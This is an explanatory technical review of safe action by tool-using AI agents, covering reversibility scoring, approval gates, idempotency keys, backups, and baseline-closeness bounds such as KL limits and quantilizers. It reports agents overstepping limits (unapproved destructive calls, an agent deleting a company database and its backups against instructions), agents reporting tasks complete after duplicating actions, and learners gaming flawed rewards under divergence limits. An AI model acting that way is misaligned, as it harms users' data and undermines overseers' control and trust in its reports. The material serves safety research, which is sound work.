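Each declaration also includes whether the call is repeat-safe and which resources it reads and changes. A call is repeat-safe if making it twice leaves the same result as making it once. Setting a status to "archived" is repeat-safe, but sending an email isn't. As for resources, an update to record 17 touches only that record, while a deletion with an unknown filter could touch every record.

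A program can use these facts to check a finished episode without asking a person or another model. It replays the calls and confirms that the user approved every destructive one, that the agent never repeated a write that isn't safe to repeat, and that the agent read the data before each change.

Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on correct EffectWorld episodes. Its success rate on familiar kinds of office task rose from 53 to 99 percent. The original model made 94 destructive calls without approval in 498 tasks, and the fine-tuned model made none.

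Fine-tuning on the better of two training mixes raised success in the shop, where the tools were unfamiliar, from 74 to 83 percent, but the safe habit carried over only partly. Destructive calls without approval rose from 7 in 547 tasks to 24 with that mix and 37 with the other. The fine-tuned models paid without asking in roughly half to two-thirds of the purchase tasks. Stating each tool's effect in its description and varying the tools' names during training reduced the number of unapproved destructive calls from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

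Enforcing the rule outside the model is therefore safer. A program that reads the declaration can refuse any destructive call that lacks approval, whether or not the agent is familiar with the tool. This works only if the declaration exists and is correct. Finding undeclared changes requires a separate audit.

Most tools declare very little about their effects. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has four optional yes-or-no hints for whether a tool is read-only, is destructive, is safe to repeat, and deals with the outside world. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry. It found that 74 percent had at least one hint, but this fell to 53 percent after excluding a single publisher that had supplied 45 percent of the tools. Only 12.9 percent had a usable statement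 about whether they were destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers at random and found no hints on 58.8 percent of 2,766 tools. The protocol doesn't enforce the hints, and none of them can describe how to undo a call.

### What it takes to undo an action

An action can be reversed, which restores the previous state exactly, or compensated for, which reaches an acceptable state with some loss, such as the fee for cancelling a booking. If neither is possible, the action is irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, connect these distinctions to sagas, a database technique from 1987 in which each step of a long job has a compensating step that runs if the job fails. They point out that once an agent has taken an action that needs compensation, better planning cannot avoid the loss. Only a change to the tools can reduce it,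 for example by adding an undo command or postponing the irreversible steps.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples are again for the database agent.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | read a record | act freely |
| R1, restorable | change a status after saving the old one | act, then notify the operator |
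| R2, compensable | place an order that the company can cancel for a known fee | ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | change who can log in | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | email a customer's details to a stranger | never act alone |

The class depends on the call's most serious effect, and a call that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. For a call to be restorable, three things must be true:

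- A complete record of the previous state exists.
- The agent or its operator already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 real tools and labelled 31 of them restorable. When Sufi reviewed those labels, he kept one and moved the other 30 to a more serious class. His review was not an independent check, because he mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, but it shows how much a label depends on assumptions about backups and onlookers.

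Restoring a saved copy exactly can still do harm. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

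The same problem arises in databases. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool for SQLite, a widely used database program, that makes each change permanent before it returns a result, so a later rollback command has nothing to cancel. Undoing the change requires a saved copy of the old value and a conditional update, such as "set record 17 back to active, but only if its status is still archived". If a colleague has since marked the record as disputed, the update finds no match and leaves the colleague's change in place.

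In another test, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table made the database look as it had at the start, but also destroyed the row. Operators who check an undo only by comparing the result with the starting state would miss this loss.

### Scoring a sequence by its weakest step

An agent usually makes several calls, and all of them may need undoing. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that looks for a way to undo each proposed change before it happens. Learned reset policies discover what they can undo by trying, whereas POLAR relies on a list that people write for each set of tools. It gives every undo step $u$ a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1:

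- An exact inverse scores $w$, the list-writer's confidence in the entry.
- An undo that works only under some condition scores $w$ if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- Compensation scores $w(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the share lost to fees or other lasting costs.
- An action that uses something up for good, or that reaches the outside world, scores 0.

The score of a whole undo sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

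$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u).$$

The gate blocks any call that scores below 0.80. Suppose the database agent tries to retire record 17, which duplicates the newer record 52. With plausible weights, its four calls get the following scores.

| Call | How to undo it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Set record 17's status to "archived" | set it back to "active" | 1.00 |
| Copy its phone number into record 52 | restore the old number, if the version history has it | 0.99 |
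| Cancel the customer's scheduled reminder | create a new one, which loses its place in the queue | 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855 |
| Email the owner | impossible | 0 |

The first three calls score 0.855 together and pass. Adding the email lowers the score to 0, so the gate rejects the sequence and reports the email as the reason. An average would have been 0.71, and enough harmless calls would have raised it above 0.80. A minimum prevents harmless calls from hiding an irreversible one, but it also ignores accumulation, so cancelling a thousand reminders still scores 0.855.

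The score depends on the tools. A delete tool that destroys the record scores 0, while one that moves it to a recycle bin might score 0.99 as long as the record stays there.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six language models as agents. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, where the reward runs from 0 to 1. The two strongest models lost 0.07 and 0.12 there, and more than 0.2 in the shop, where the gate often blocked returns and exchanges. Irreversibility alone is no reason to refuse an exchange, since the customer may well want it.

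The airline gains are also weak evidence for the scoring. Kang and colleagues tried letting the gate accept only exact inverses. The airline's list has none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet the reward of the one model they tested rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Perhaps weak agents do better whenever something stops them from acting. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

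A gate can send an action to a person for approval instead of blocking it, but this takes up a lot of the person's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied a gate based on their classes to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. The gate would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, 10,000 training episodes would produce about 16,000 approval requests.

### Transactions and compensation

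Databases offer a stronger safeguard, the transaction, which is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. If the agent archives forty records inside one transaction and a check at the end fails, the database discards all forty changes. Cancelling the transaction doesn't undo actions outside the database, such as sending an email.

Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is over the limit, so the agent cancels both bookings. The hotel refunds the money, but the airline doesn't.

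They list eight ways in which the outside world can end up different from what the agent intended. Three arise when the agent doesn't know whether a call took effect. It may repeat the call, carry on as though it had worked, or try to reverse something that never happened. Three more arise within a single job: an effect survives after the agent cancels the job, an offer letter goes out before anyone approves the hire, or invitations name a meeting room that the agent later releases. The other two involve another party. Two agents may make conflicting changes to the same file, or a supplier may start work on an offer that the agent then withdraws.

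Compensation can't undo the supplier's work, so the only remedy is to delay what outsiders see. The database agent could put its notices in an outbox, and an operator could check the night's changes in the morning before releasing the notices. The fourth call in the example would then score 1, because queueing an email is reversible, and the irreversible step of sending it would come after the check.

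An outbox doesn't help when a job needs two irreversible actions from different services, such as charging a card and sending a receipt. If the program crashes between them, the customer could be charged without getting a receipt. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that only the services can prevent this, by each preparing its action first and then completing both together.

Acting on a false belief can also cause irreversible harm. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that share a memory. Suppose an agent notes that an order qualifies for a refund. The system blocks every irreversible call, including the refund, until the note has passed checks on its source, its dates and any conflicting notes. If an accepted note later turns out to be false, the system traces which actions followed from it, marks the reversible ones for compensation and logs the others as leaked.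 In tests with five language models, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that never led to a harmful action downstream. However, Li and colleagues designed the tests themselves, and the system records that compensation is due but does not carry it out.

### Repeated writes

Retrying a call that seems to have failed can repeat its effect, because the first attempt may have worked. When a request to send an email times out, the mail server may never have received it, may have sent the email and lost the reply, or may still be working on it.

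Li measured how nine recent models handle such cases in LIMBO, over nearly 26,000 episodes. When only the reply was lost, leading models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in just 0.5 percent of episodes. The much higher rates that Kovalenko and Redchych cite come from two other faults. When the request was still in progress, the models checked, found no sign of the action, and sent the request again, which led to duplicates in 56 percent of episodes. When the network delivered a single request twice, no error warned the agent, and the action was duplicated in 74 percent of episodes. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. An agent rewarded only for completing tasks has no incentive to behave differently.

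Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem in general. A request to email a customer might be lost for good, or it might be stuck and take effect in ten minutes. Until then, everything the agent can read is the same in both cases. An agent that reliably gets the email sent within five minutes when the request is lost must resend the request. It will therefore also resend it when the request is only stuck, and the customer will get two emails.

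Waiting before checking on a request helps if the longest it can be delayed is known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes before checking did everything exactly once in 99 percent of episodes. With delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour did so in only 84 percent.

An idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request, works better. The service acts on each label at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can retry any number of times. When Li made every service accept keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

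The program that runs the calls should therefore create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and the current time slot. Including the time slot can cause two errors. If slots last an hour, a request at 1:59 and its retry at 2:01 get different keys, while two identical notices that the agent meant to send at 1:10 and 1:40 get the same key. A key based on the step in the task would avoid both errors.

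An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions, but it doesn't show the agent whether the action happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested this by losing or delaying replies. Simple designs repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials and left its outcome unclear in all 100. A design that also compared its log with the service's records afterwards had no duplicates and no unclear outcomes. Without that comparison, it still prevented duplicates but couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

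### Backups that survive the mistake

All of these methods assume that a mistake leaves intact whatever is needed to undo it. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a test environment. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who said that the agent also deleted the backups of the database's storage volume. A single call to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

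*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's database despite an instruction not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission. Afterwards, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Its access token gave it much broader powers than its task required. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided to do.

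A backup protects a database only if the two aren't lost together. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being lost in any year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If one tool call can delete both, the chance is closer to 1 in 100, and the backup adds almost no protection. The agent's account should have no control over the backup, which is best kept with a different provider.

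A weakest-step score might not reflect this danger. POLAR checks its conditions against the state before the call and doesn't simulate the state afterwards, but the conditions have to hold after the call. A deletion that counts as reversible "while a backup exists" would therefore pass the check even if it destroyed the backup.

PocketOS was lucky to get its data back. Railway recovered it, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

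Such a delay is long enough when a whole database disappears, because everyone notices, but the loss of a single contract may go unnoticed until someone needs it. Suppose customers ask for a needed record an average of 90 days after the agent deletes it, with the same chance on each day. A 48-hour delay then saves $1-e^{-2/90}$, or about 2 percent, of the needed records. A recycle bin that keeps records for 30 days saves 28 percent, and saving 90 percent takes 207 days.

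With a bin that keeps records that long, the database agent could experiment with deletions. If it deletes forty records a night and people need four of them, only 0.4 a night are lost for good, which is within the budget of 1. The agent must not have permission to empty the bin. It will learn slowly, because it still takes three months to find out that a record was needed.

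## What does staying close to the baseline guarantee against hidden costs?

A recycle bin helps only if someone realizes that a missing record caused a problem. If archiving a record also makes the billing program stop that customer's automatic refunds, the lost refunds are a hidden cost, meaning harm from side effects that the stated safety cost doesn't count.

The baseline policy archives ten records a night. If nine in a hundred of those customers have refunds due, its hidden cost averages 0.9 a night. Its stated cost is 0.2, so the true harm is 1.1, which already exceeds the budget of 1. The learning algorithm receives only the stated cost, so it calculates a slack of 0.8 and uses it. If it settles on a policy that archives forty records a night at a stated cost of 1, that policy passes every test even though its hidden cost is 3.6 and its true harm is 4.6.

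### Where the feasibility proof breaks

The safety proof for OptPess-LP establishes that, with high probability, every policy $\pi$ that the agent runs satisfies

$$J_C(\pi) \;\le\; \bar J_C(\pi) \;\le\; d,$$

where $J_C$ is the expected stated cost, $\bar J_C$ is its pessimistic estimate and $d$ is the budget. Both inequalities hold in the example. But the operators need $J_C(\pi)+J_U(\pi)\le d$, where $J_U$ is the expected hidden cost, and the first inequality no longer delivers that. The caution that the algorithm adds to its estimates covers errors in measuring a cost that the agent observes, and the agent never observes $J_U$. More data make this worse. Early in learning, the added caution may be large enough to cover the hidden cost by accident, but it shrinks as the counts grow and the hidden cost doesn't.

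If the baseline has a cost of 1.1, mixing it with a more harmful policy can't bring the cost down to the limit of 1. Projection can correct only the violations included in the safety cost.

The main defence against hidden harm is to keep the learner close to the baseline, which doesn't require measuring the harm. The operators may know nothing about the refunds, but they have watched the baseline for years and found its overall results tolerable. If the learner stays close to the baseline, its unknown harms should stay close to the baseline's. How much this guarantees depends on how closeness is measured.

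### Limiting how often the learner acts differently

The total variation distance between two policies in a given state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. Imagine running the learner and the baseline side by side, with the same luck from the environment and with random choices matched as closely as possible. While they are in the same state, they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that they have parted by step $h$ is therefore at most $h\varepsilon$. If each step has a hidden cost between 0 and 1, the learner's expected hidden cost at step $h$ exceeds the baseline's by at most $h\varepsilon$. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the excess is at most

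$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} h\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and fifty calls, the bound is 1.275. The database agent's hidden cost could rise from 0.9 to nearly 2.2 a night, although the agent departs from the baseline on at most 5 percent of nights. The bound grows with the square of the episode length because one call that departs from the baseline can make every later call harmful. If such a call could do harm only when the agent makes it, the excess would be at most $\varepsilon H$, or 0.05.

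To hold the excess harm to 0.1, the agent could differ from the baseline in at most one call in 12,750. The same argument limits how much reward the agent can gain, so an agent this restricted could hardly improve on the baseline. The bound on harm assumes that each call does at most one unit. If a single call can destroy forty records, the bound is forty times as large.

Algorithms usually control the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. A common trust region of 0.01 therefore allows a distance of up to 0.07. Over fifty calls, the bound on extra harm is then 90 units, which is more than the 50 units of harm the agent can do in a night.

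Total variation also gives no extra penalty to actions that the baseline never takes. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, an agent whose baseline never empties the database could empty it once in every thousand opportunities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent maximising reward under a total variation limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions that the limit was supposed to prevent, even if the baseline is perfectly trustworthy.

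### Choosing among things the baseline might do

A quantilizer samples behaviours from the baseline and uses the reward only to choose among them. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The database agent's operators could approximate a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ by simulating a hundred nights of baseline behaviour, ranking them by reward and having the agent carry out one of the best ten at random.

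Restricting the choice to the best fraction $q$ makes each remaining behaviour at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $D(a)$ is the baseline's probability of behaviour $a$, $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's and $u(a)\ge 0$ is the hidden cost, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,u(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,u(a).$$

The guarantee holds even if nobody knows what $u$ is. A disaster that the baseline causes on one night in a million happens on at most one night in 100,000, and one that it never causes remains impossible. Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same guarantee earns more reward. If any behaviour became more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the baseline, the hidden cost might lie entirely in that behaviour and break the guarantee. The best strategy within this limit raises the highest-reward behaviours to it and drops the rest.

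The guarantee is less reassuring when the baseline often causes harm. The hidden cost of 0.9 a night could grow to 9 with $q = 0.1$, or to 1.8 with $q = 0.5$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of how to estimate the baseline's expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. A clean record helps only a little. By the $3/n$ rule, a thousand nights without a disaster put the baseline's disaster rate below 0.3 percent, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could raise that limit to 3 percent.

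The factor also multiplies if the agent quantilizes each call separately. Over five calls with $q = 0.1$, a sequence can become $10^5 = 100{,}000$ times as likely. A harmful combination that the baseline would produce on one night in a million could then occur on one night in ten, even if each call looks ordinary by itself. Quantilizing the whole sequence keeps the factor at 10, but the agent has to compare entire plans before it makes the first call.

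*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes this comparison tractable by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty attached to individual steps. Its algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time. The refund example fits this assumption because each archived record does its own harm. A sequence of calls that is harmful only in combination fits only if the state records the earlier calls.

The guarantee also assumes that the unmeasured effects are all bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee disappears if they can also be good without limit. Suppose the baseline's archiving does 2.9 units of hidden harm a night, while its emails do 2 units of hidden good by prompting owners to correct their records, so the net harm is 0.9. If the highest-reward nights involve much more archiving and no email, a quantilizer with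 $q = 0.1$ could do up to 29 units of harm and no good, far more than 9 units, which is ten times the baseline's net harm. An agent is guaranteed to preserve the baseline's balance of harm and good only if it imitates the baseline exactly.

Carey's experiments with quantilizers gave mixed results. They used human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, with rewards that left out part of the goal. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the goal was to travel without falling. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the real goal than agents that maximised the stated reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, at $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.

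### Why a small Kullback–Leibler divergence allows rare disasters

The penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the baseline makes a certain destructive call with probability $b$ and the learner makes it with probability $p$, and nothing else changes, the divergence is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{b} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}.$$

Raising the probability of the destructive call from one in a million to one in a hundred incurs a penalty of $0.0921 - 0.0099$, or about 0.082 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Archiving 70 percent of stale records instead of 50 percent is a modest change, yet it incurs about the same penalty as making that call ten thousand times as likely. If the call destroys 10,000 records, the expected loss per opportunity rises from 0.01 records to 100.

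The divergence becomes infinite when the learner takes an action that the baseline gives zero probability. This helps if the baseline is hand-written and has no delete command, but much less if it is a language model, which gives almost every tool call some probability.

How much a learner can gain from rare events depends on how wrong the reward can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed reward errors from heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme mistakes are still rare but much less so. With heavy tails, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a Kullback–Leibler penalty while being no more useful than the baseline.

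Suppose the chance that the baseline produces an answer with a mistaken score above $x$ is $1/x^2$. An agent that gives answers scoring at least 100,000 one time in a thousand, and otherwise answers as the baseline does, raises its average score by about 100, but its divergence from the baseline is only about 0.015 nats. If the chance were $e^{-x}$ instead, which is a light tail, the same change would produce a divergence of about 100 nats. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

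### When the baseline is an imitation of people

People might trust a careful clerk, but the learner usually stays close to a model that imitates the clerk. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the imitator doesn't imply staying close to the clerk. Suppose the clerk never deletes anything, while the imitator assigns deletion a probability of one in a million because it can't rule it out. The imitator is almost perfect by the usual training measure, but a learner that copies it exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the clerk.

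Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that averages over every computable hypothesis about the people it watched and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the clerk and add a clause: "but once event $E$ happens, do whatever earns the most reward."
2. If $E$ has never happened, both versions fit all the data equally well.
3. If the clause takes $\Delta$ extra bits to write as a program, the new version has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
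4. The learner can wait for $E$ and then behave as the clause describes, at a total cost of at most about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats.

If the clause took 20 bits, the imitator would give this behaviour a probability of about one in a million, and the learner could adopt it by diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats. That total doesn't grow with the length of the episode, because the learner only has to switch once. The database agent might wait for the first night after a software upgrade to do so. Collecting more demonstrations removes such opportunities extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

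Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The learner wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's side, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. The learner started from Mixtral and, by design, could not diverge from it by more than a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward model scored this as neutral, which was safer than risking a real reply. The learner used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, the imitator itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more. With 10 nats, the learner managed this only part of the time. In longer conversations, silence was at least as frequent, although the same allowance had to cover more text.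 A language model judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat learner's in 89 percent of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat learner's in 85 percent.

A learner allowed 10 nats of divergence from the baseline can make certain anything the baseline does with a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the learner had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. The experiment shows a learner diverging from the baseline to switch to a simple behaviour, then continuing that behaviour with little further divergence, which is the step on which the theorem depends. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator, the harm was minor, and the results include only six trained agents.

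Their proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose three hypotheses about the clerk remain:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Email the owner | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Delete | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.22 |

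If the true description of the clerk is among the plausible hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the clerk does. A learner therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the clerk, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to ask a person, though less often over time. No one knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using a small group of models instead where catastrophe is possible.

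### Comparing the situations that two policies reach

Two policies can choose nearly the same actions in every state and still reach very different states over time. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward put too much weight on the price of insulin, so the learner gave slightly less at each step. No single dose looked unusual, but the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost any penalty based only on action probabilities can favour a policy that is worse than the baseline. The total variation bound is consistent with this result because it limits the damage but doesn't guarantee an improvement, and it weakens as episodes get longer.

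Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each combination of state and action. They use the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the two occupancy measures. For a single decision, raising a destructive call from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100, while archiving 70 percent of records instead of 50 percent gives 0.16. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two changes was the same.

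Their proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gives a direct limit on hidden cost:

$$\text{extra hidden cost per call} \;\le\; \sigma_U\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation of the hidden cost of the baseline's calls. If the baseline stops an average of 0.9 refunds in a night of fifty calls, and no call stops more than one, $\sigma_U$ is about 0.13. A chi-squared divergence of 0.01 then allows at most 0.66 extra stopped refunds a night. But nobody has measured the hidden cost, and rare disasters can make $\sigma_U$ large. If one baseline call in a million destroys 10,000 records, $\sigma_U$ is 10, and the same divergence allows the expected loss to rise from 0.5 records a night to about 50.

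Laidlaw and colleagues' own theorem concerns reward. They assume that the stated reward $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ have a correlation of $r$ over the baseline's states and actions. If $\tilde g$ and $g$ are the learner's gains over the baseline in each, measured in standard deviations, then

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With a stated gain of 0.3 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.16, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.075. A correlation of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any gain, because the lower bound is negative. The theorem applies only if the learner never goes where the baseline has zero chance of going. It also covers only the net result, so a policy that stops more refunds can still show a gain by earning more, even if it exceeds a company's separate limit on harm.

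The table gives the true reward in five simulated tasks after training on a flawed reward. Higher is better, and results for traffic and blood sugar are in thousands.

| Task | Baseline | No penalty | Kullback–Leibler on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
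| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every learner did worse than its baseline. The chi-squared penalty beat the baseline in all five tasks, though it achieved only a small part of the possible gain in the pandemic task. These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which operators with a hidden cost can't do. For a chatbot that answers once, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for agents that use tools.

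In practice, a neural network has to estimate the chi-squared divergence by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained this network too little, so their learners still visited states that the baseline never visits, where the true reward can be arbitrarily bad. Training the network longer greatly reduced such visits.

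Liu, Sun and Zheng also train the learner directly against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation. In the numerical example, their guaranteed gain is 0.081 instead of 0.075. In experiments, their policies had better worst-case results and comparable true rewards. However, they leave episodes that went where the baseline never goes out of the worst-case scores, and report the frequency of such visits separately. In the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks, the network detected no such visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng concede that it may have missed rare events, and leave detecting them as an open problem.

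### What closeness cannot fix

A learner that behaves exactly like the baseline still stops 0.9 refunds a night. Every bound here limits only how much more harm the learner can do than the baseline, so if the baseline's true cost is 1.1, none of them can guarantee that the learner stays within a budget of 1.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the operators treat each new policy as the next baseline, small changes add up. After 200 updates, each at a total variation distance of 0.001 from the previous policy, the agent could differ from the original in one call out of five.

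The baseline can start doing more hidden harm because the world changes, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the company enrols every customer in automatic refunds. The ten records the baseline archives each night then stop ten refunds instead of 0.9, but a learner that copies the baseline exactly still has a distance of zero by every measure. Comparing the learner with old logs instead of the baseline's current behaviour might reveal the change, but only if the logs record who is enrolled.

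Staying close to the baseline can even prevent an agent from taking a step that would avoid the hidden cost. For example, an agent could avoid the cost entirely by looking up a customer's refunds before archiving the record. But if the baseline never makes that check, a quantilizer never will either, and adding this harmless step makes both the Kullback–Leibler and the chi-squared divergence from the baseline infinite.

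## What should side effects be measured against?

Staying close to the baseline policy can't prevent harm that the baseline itself does. A side-effect penalty instead compares the state of the world with a reference outcome, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and lowers the agent's reward according to the difference. If the reference is inaction, every record that the baseline archives counts as a change. Every refund that stops as a result also counts if the agent's model of the world includes refunds, even if nobody listed them as something to protect.

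Amodei and colleagues explain why penalising change in general might reduce harm. The world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

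Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the reference outcome, $d$ measures how much they differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a strict constraint, a penalty allows changes that the task requires. For example, the reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a few seconds shouldn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase on the way.

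### Penalising lost options

The simplest measure of difference is whether the agent could still get to the reference outcome. But it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has to do one irreversible thing has no reason to avoid others. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, averaged over all of them:

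$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\big(0,\; R(x';y)-R(x;y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $x'$ is the reference outcome, and the sum covers all $N$ possible states $y$. $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. It equals $\gamma_r^{\,n}$ if getting there takes $n$ steps, where $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor, and 0 if the agent can't reach $y$ from $x$.

Suppose the database holds a single record, which is active, archived or deleted. In one step, the agent can archive an active record, restore an archived one, or delete either. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and inaction as the reference, the reachabilities are as follows.

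| State to reach | If the agent does nothing | After archiving | After deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Archived | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average reduction | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Deleting the record costs 19 times as much as archiving it, although nobody told the agent that deletion is worse.

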